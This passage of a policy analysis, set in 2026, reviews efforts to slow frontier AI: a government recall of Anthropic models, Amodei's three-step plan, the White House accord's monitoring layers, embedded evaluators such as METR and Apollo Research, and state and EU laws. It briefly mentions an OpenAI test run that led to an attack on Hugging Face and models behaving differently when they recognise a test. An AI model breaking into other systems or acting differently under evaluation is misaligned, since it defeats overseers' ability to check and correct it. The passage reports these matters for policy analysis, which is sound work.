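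The financial cost was probably modest for a company of Anthropic's size. By September it was earning about $65 billion a year, or about $3.4 billion over 19 days. The loss must have been much smaller than that, since Anthropic had other models to sell. Customers who had built products on the two withdrawn models had to find substitutes, and anyone using those models to repair software lost that help.

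Secrecy may do more harm. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Developers can't prepare for a standard they haven't seen, and critics of the government may fear being singled out. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes Amodei as a "MAGA bogeyman". Outsiders can't tell whether that had anything to do with the June order, and published criteria would have made it easier to tell.

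The order worked because Anthropic ran the models on computers it controlled. Officials could not have recalled an open-weight model in the same way. But the government evidently had considerable power over closed American models. By September it was clear that Trump did not want to use that power to slow the whole industry.

### A request for tools and a three-step plan

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 asked the American government for tools to slow AI research, not for a pause. They explained that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,386 signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's AI division and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. These leaders were among the people best placed to slow research inside their companies, so their appeal to the government suggests they did not think they could do it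 by themselves.

Some of them added personal comments. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thought such an effort would work only if it was international, and warned that "a bad implementation can make things worse". John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

Amodei, who had signed too, published his three-step plan on 12 September. In the first step, each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as an employee, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. In the second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. In the third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step, and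 said the steps need not happen strictly in order.

He described some forms of coordination between companies as legally challenging without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. Even companies that sincerely want to slow down together may therefore need the government's permission, and each can cite this as a respectable reason to wait.

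Musk replied that Amodei was right, and Altman told Fortune that rules and standards were not ready for further progress. TechRadar collected these reactions in *Pacing the Frontier*, an article with the same title as the employees' statement. Agreement among the three competitors was new, and they had more to lose from a slowdown than most signers of the earlier letters. But Musk had also supported a pause in 2023 while starting an AI company, so his approval of an essay is weak evidence about what xAI would do.

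Trump rejected a slowdown because he thought it would let China catch up. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he told reporters. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the United States and the world, and China's government also dismissed the calls for a slowdown, describing them as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook". Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said confrontation and malicious competition would only disrupt the global governance of AI.

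The Chinese reply exposed a difficulty in Amodei's plan to keep China behind with export controls while persuading it to cooperate. Chinese officials may reasonably see the slowdown as part of the effort to contain them. The two aims can be compatible, since Cold War rivals signed arms treaties while restricting trade with each other. But a country that expects to stay permanently behind under an agreement has little reason to accept it.

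In the United States, Karpf objected to the companies designing their own restraints. He thought Amodei was sincere, but warned that Anthropic could revise its promises if they became inconvenient. Karpf preferred to rely on agencies with legal powers, and cited Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who argued that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for harm.

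Amodei's position is closer to this than Karpf suggests. His September essay called on governments to require evaluators at other leading companies. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing in November that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution, because one company's defection could endanger the public. Karpf is still right that until a legislature acts, the companies decide how much restraint to accept.

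### The White House accord and the hotline

The government's main answer came on 29 September, when Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all took part. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that the companies promised to set up:

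1. Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including any tendency to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and hears from the auditors directly.

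The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, but it leaves open turning the measures into law later. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The accord could prevent some accidents if the companies keep these promises. OpenAI had not run its alarm software on the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face, and the accord's monitoring would cover both training and deployment. But the accord doesn't limit how quickly a company may develop AI, set a level of danger at which it must stop, or penalize broken promises. Basu reports that on the day of the signing, OpenAI announced a series of products meant to make AI more capable and independent.

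The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, during a Chinese state visit to Washington. Amodei welcomed it in a footnote to his November essay. A hotline doesn't restrict what either country may build, and it works only if a country that has an accident is willing to report it. It could help slow AI indirectly, because officials who already talk about accidents may find it easier to negotiate a larger agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their own hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But they had already been negotiating over tests for years, whereas talks about limiting AI have barely begun.

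### Evaluators inside the companies

The first step of Amodei's plan has progressed the most. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a team from METR employee-like access. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

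METR started work at Anthropic in August and published two reports on 5 November. One estimated that Anthropic's progress had sped up to 1.9 times the earlier rate, or 1.4 times when METR includes other companies' models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

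In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought Anthropic might by then have crossed its own early-warning threshold for automated research. Disagreements like this are useful to regulators, who would otherwise have only the company's judgement of how close the danger is.

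Outside review can also change what a company tells the public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the same part of Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review because it expected the company to revise the public version. Such a revision is a real achievement, but it is much easier than changing a development schedule.

Karpf doubted that evaluators could stay independent. He argued that banks tolerate resident supervisors because the law requires them to, under threat of large fines, while an AI company can remove evaluators it admitted voluntarily. He also worried about pay, because Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills earning a fifth of that will eventually be tempted to apply. He compared the likely result to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's failure to expose the fraud at its client Enron.

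METR says it took no payment from Anthropic except free use of its models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Because METR doesn't depend on a client's fees, it avoids part of the conflict of interest that Arthur Andersen had. But forgoing fees doesn't stop METR's staff from hoping for jobs at Anthropic, or give METR any power if Anthropic withdraws its access. A law could address both problems by guaranteeing access and requiring evaluators to wait a year or two before joining a company they had inspected.

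Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI for dangerous behaviour, strongly supports the arrangement. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state specific safety claims and let evaluators try to verify or disprove them. It warns that the evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on development decisions.

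That last condition matters most for slowing AI and is the hardest to check from outside. METR can publish a warning but can't halt a training run. Anthropic delayed one within weeks of METR's reports. Amodei said the company was holding itself to a higher safety standard and was not responding to any incident, which leaves open whether METR's findings influenced him.

### Laws in force

Several governments have gone beyond voluntary promises. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the main duties in the American state laws, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) covers the audits Illinois added.

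| Law | When it applies | Main duties of large developers | Can it hold back a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | Not directly |
| New York, RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Not directly |
| Illinois, SB 315 | From January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Similar duties, and a yearly independent audit | Not directly |
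| European Union, AI Act rules for general-purpose models | Since August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | Test for and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Yes, officials can restrict or recall it |

The state laws mostly make developers disclose what they are doing. New York's legislature originally passed a stronger bill, which would have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of serious harm. Lawmakers dropped that clause, the one most likely to delay a release, when they brought the bill into line with California's law.

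Disclosure could still slow a company indirectly. California's law requires a developer to follow the safety framework it publishes, so a voluntary promise to stop at some level of danger becomes legally binding. But a company can write a vague framework, and the fines are tiny relative to revenue. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which a company earning $65 billion a year takes in about every eight minutes. Developers probably worry more about bad publicity and lawsuits than about the fines.

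The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. If a model is dangerous enough, the Commission can make its developer withdraw it from the European market. That would resemble the Commerce Department's action in June, except that the Commission would be acting under published rules. Developers could still train and use the model elsewhere, and the act exempts military AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

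None of these laws limits the pace of research, and there is little sign so far that any has delayed a major model. They do create some of what a slowdown would need, including incident reports, auditors and officials who understand the industry. The audits in Illinois will not begin until 2028. By then, according to the AI Futures Project, AI may already outperform top experts at virtually everything.

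Congress has passed nothing comparable. In December 2025 Trump ordered his advisers to draft a national framework that would override conflicting state laws. The resulting proposal from the White House (2026) had not become law by July. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and their Senate leaders have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that Trump would veto anything they passed and that Congress was unlikely to have the votes to override him. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thought some Republicans might cooperate after seeing the consequences of inaction.

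### What the public wants

In an October poll, 64 per cent of Americans, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while only 8 per cent said it was developing too slowly, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 per cent said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

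People who say AI is developing "too fast" do not necessarily support a particular policy. They could be thinking of job losses, fake videos, data centres or superintelligence. Someone who wanted the government to spend more on defences and leave developers alone could give the same answer as someone who wanted a treaty. The polls also don't measure what people would give up for slower development. A respondent might favour it in general but oppose it if it delayed a cancer drug or let China take the lead, and neither possibility is part of the question.

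Wording can change poll results considerably. In 2023 YouGov found between 58 and 61 per cent support for the proposed six-month pause, depending on the wording, while Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, worded its question differently and found 51 per cent. With its 2025 statement, the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 64 per cent of American adults said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Few people would want to say they favour building something unsafe, so that wording probably raised the figure. A fairer poll would present a specific rule, its likely drawbacks and the strongest objection to it.

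Still, majorities have leaned towards caution for more than three years, across several wordings of the poll questions. A politician who proposed a modest limit would probably lose few votes. It is harder to say whether the proposal would gain any, because people can hold an opinion about AI but choose candidates for other reasons. Parthasarathy thought voters had used the November elections to show they were unhappy about AI, and Democrats seem to have concluded the same.

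### The pace since September

Releases have not slowed since Amodei published his plan. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November. It was the company's fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol the same month. In China, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro and Alibaba launched a new flagship model.

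This is weak evidence about whether the plan will work, because developers had probably done most of the work on these models before September. A company can also release more models while improving each one less. Measures of ability avoid that problem, but they do not show a slowdown either. In the results METR presented on 20 November, time horizons were still doubling faster than they had up to 2025.

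The clearest voluntary slowdown so far is Anthropic's decision to postpone pretraining its next model from November to January. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei announced the delay 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, following an offering that raised $81 billion (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). So the company was willing to disappoint some new shareholders, although the delay did not affect any model already on sale. OpenAI's training interruption in August may have been larger, but OpenAI was repairing its security after an accident and had not agreed to slow down.

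Outsiders will struggle to detect the effect of Anthropic's delay, even after the model is released. If other research continues, the delay should hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, as the AI Futures Project estimated. That is about a fifth of a point on the index METR used, while METR's estimate of the yearly gain ranges from about 23 to 42 points.
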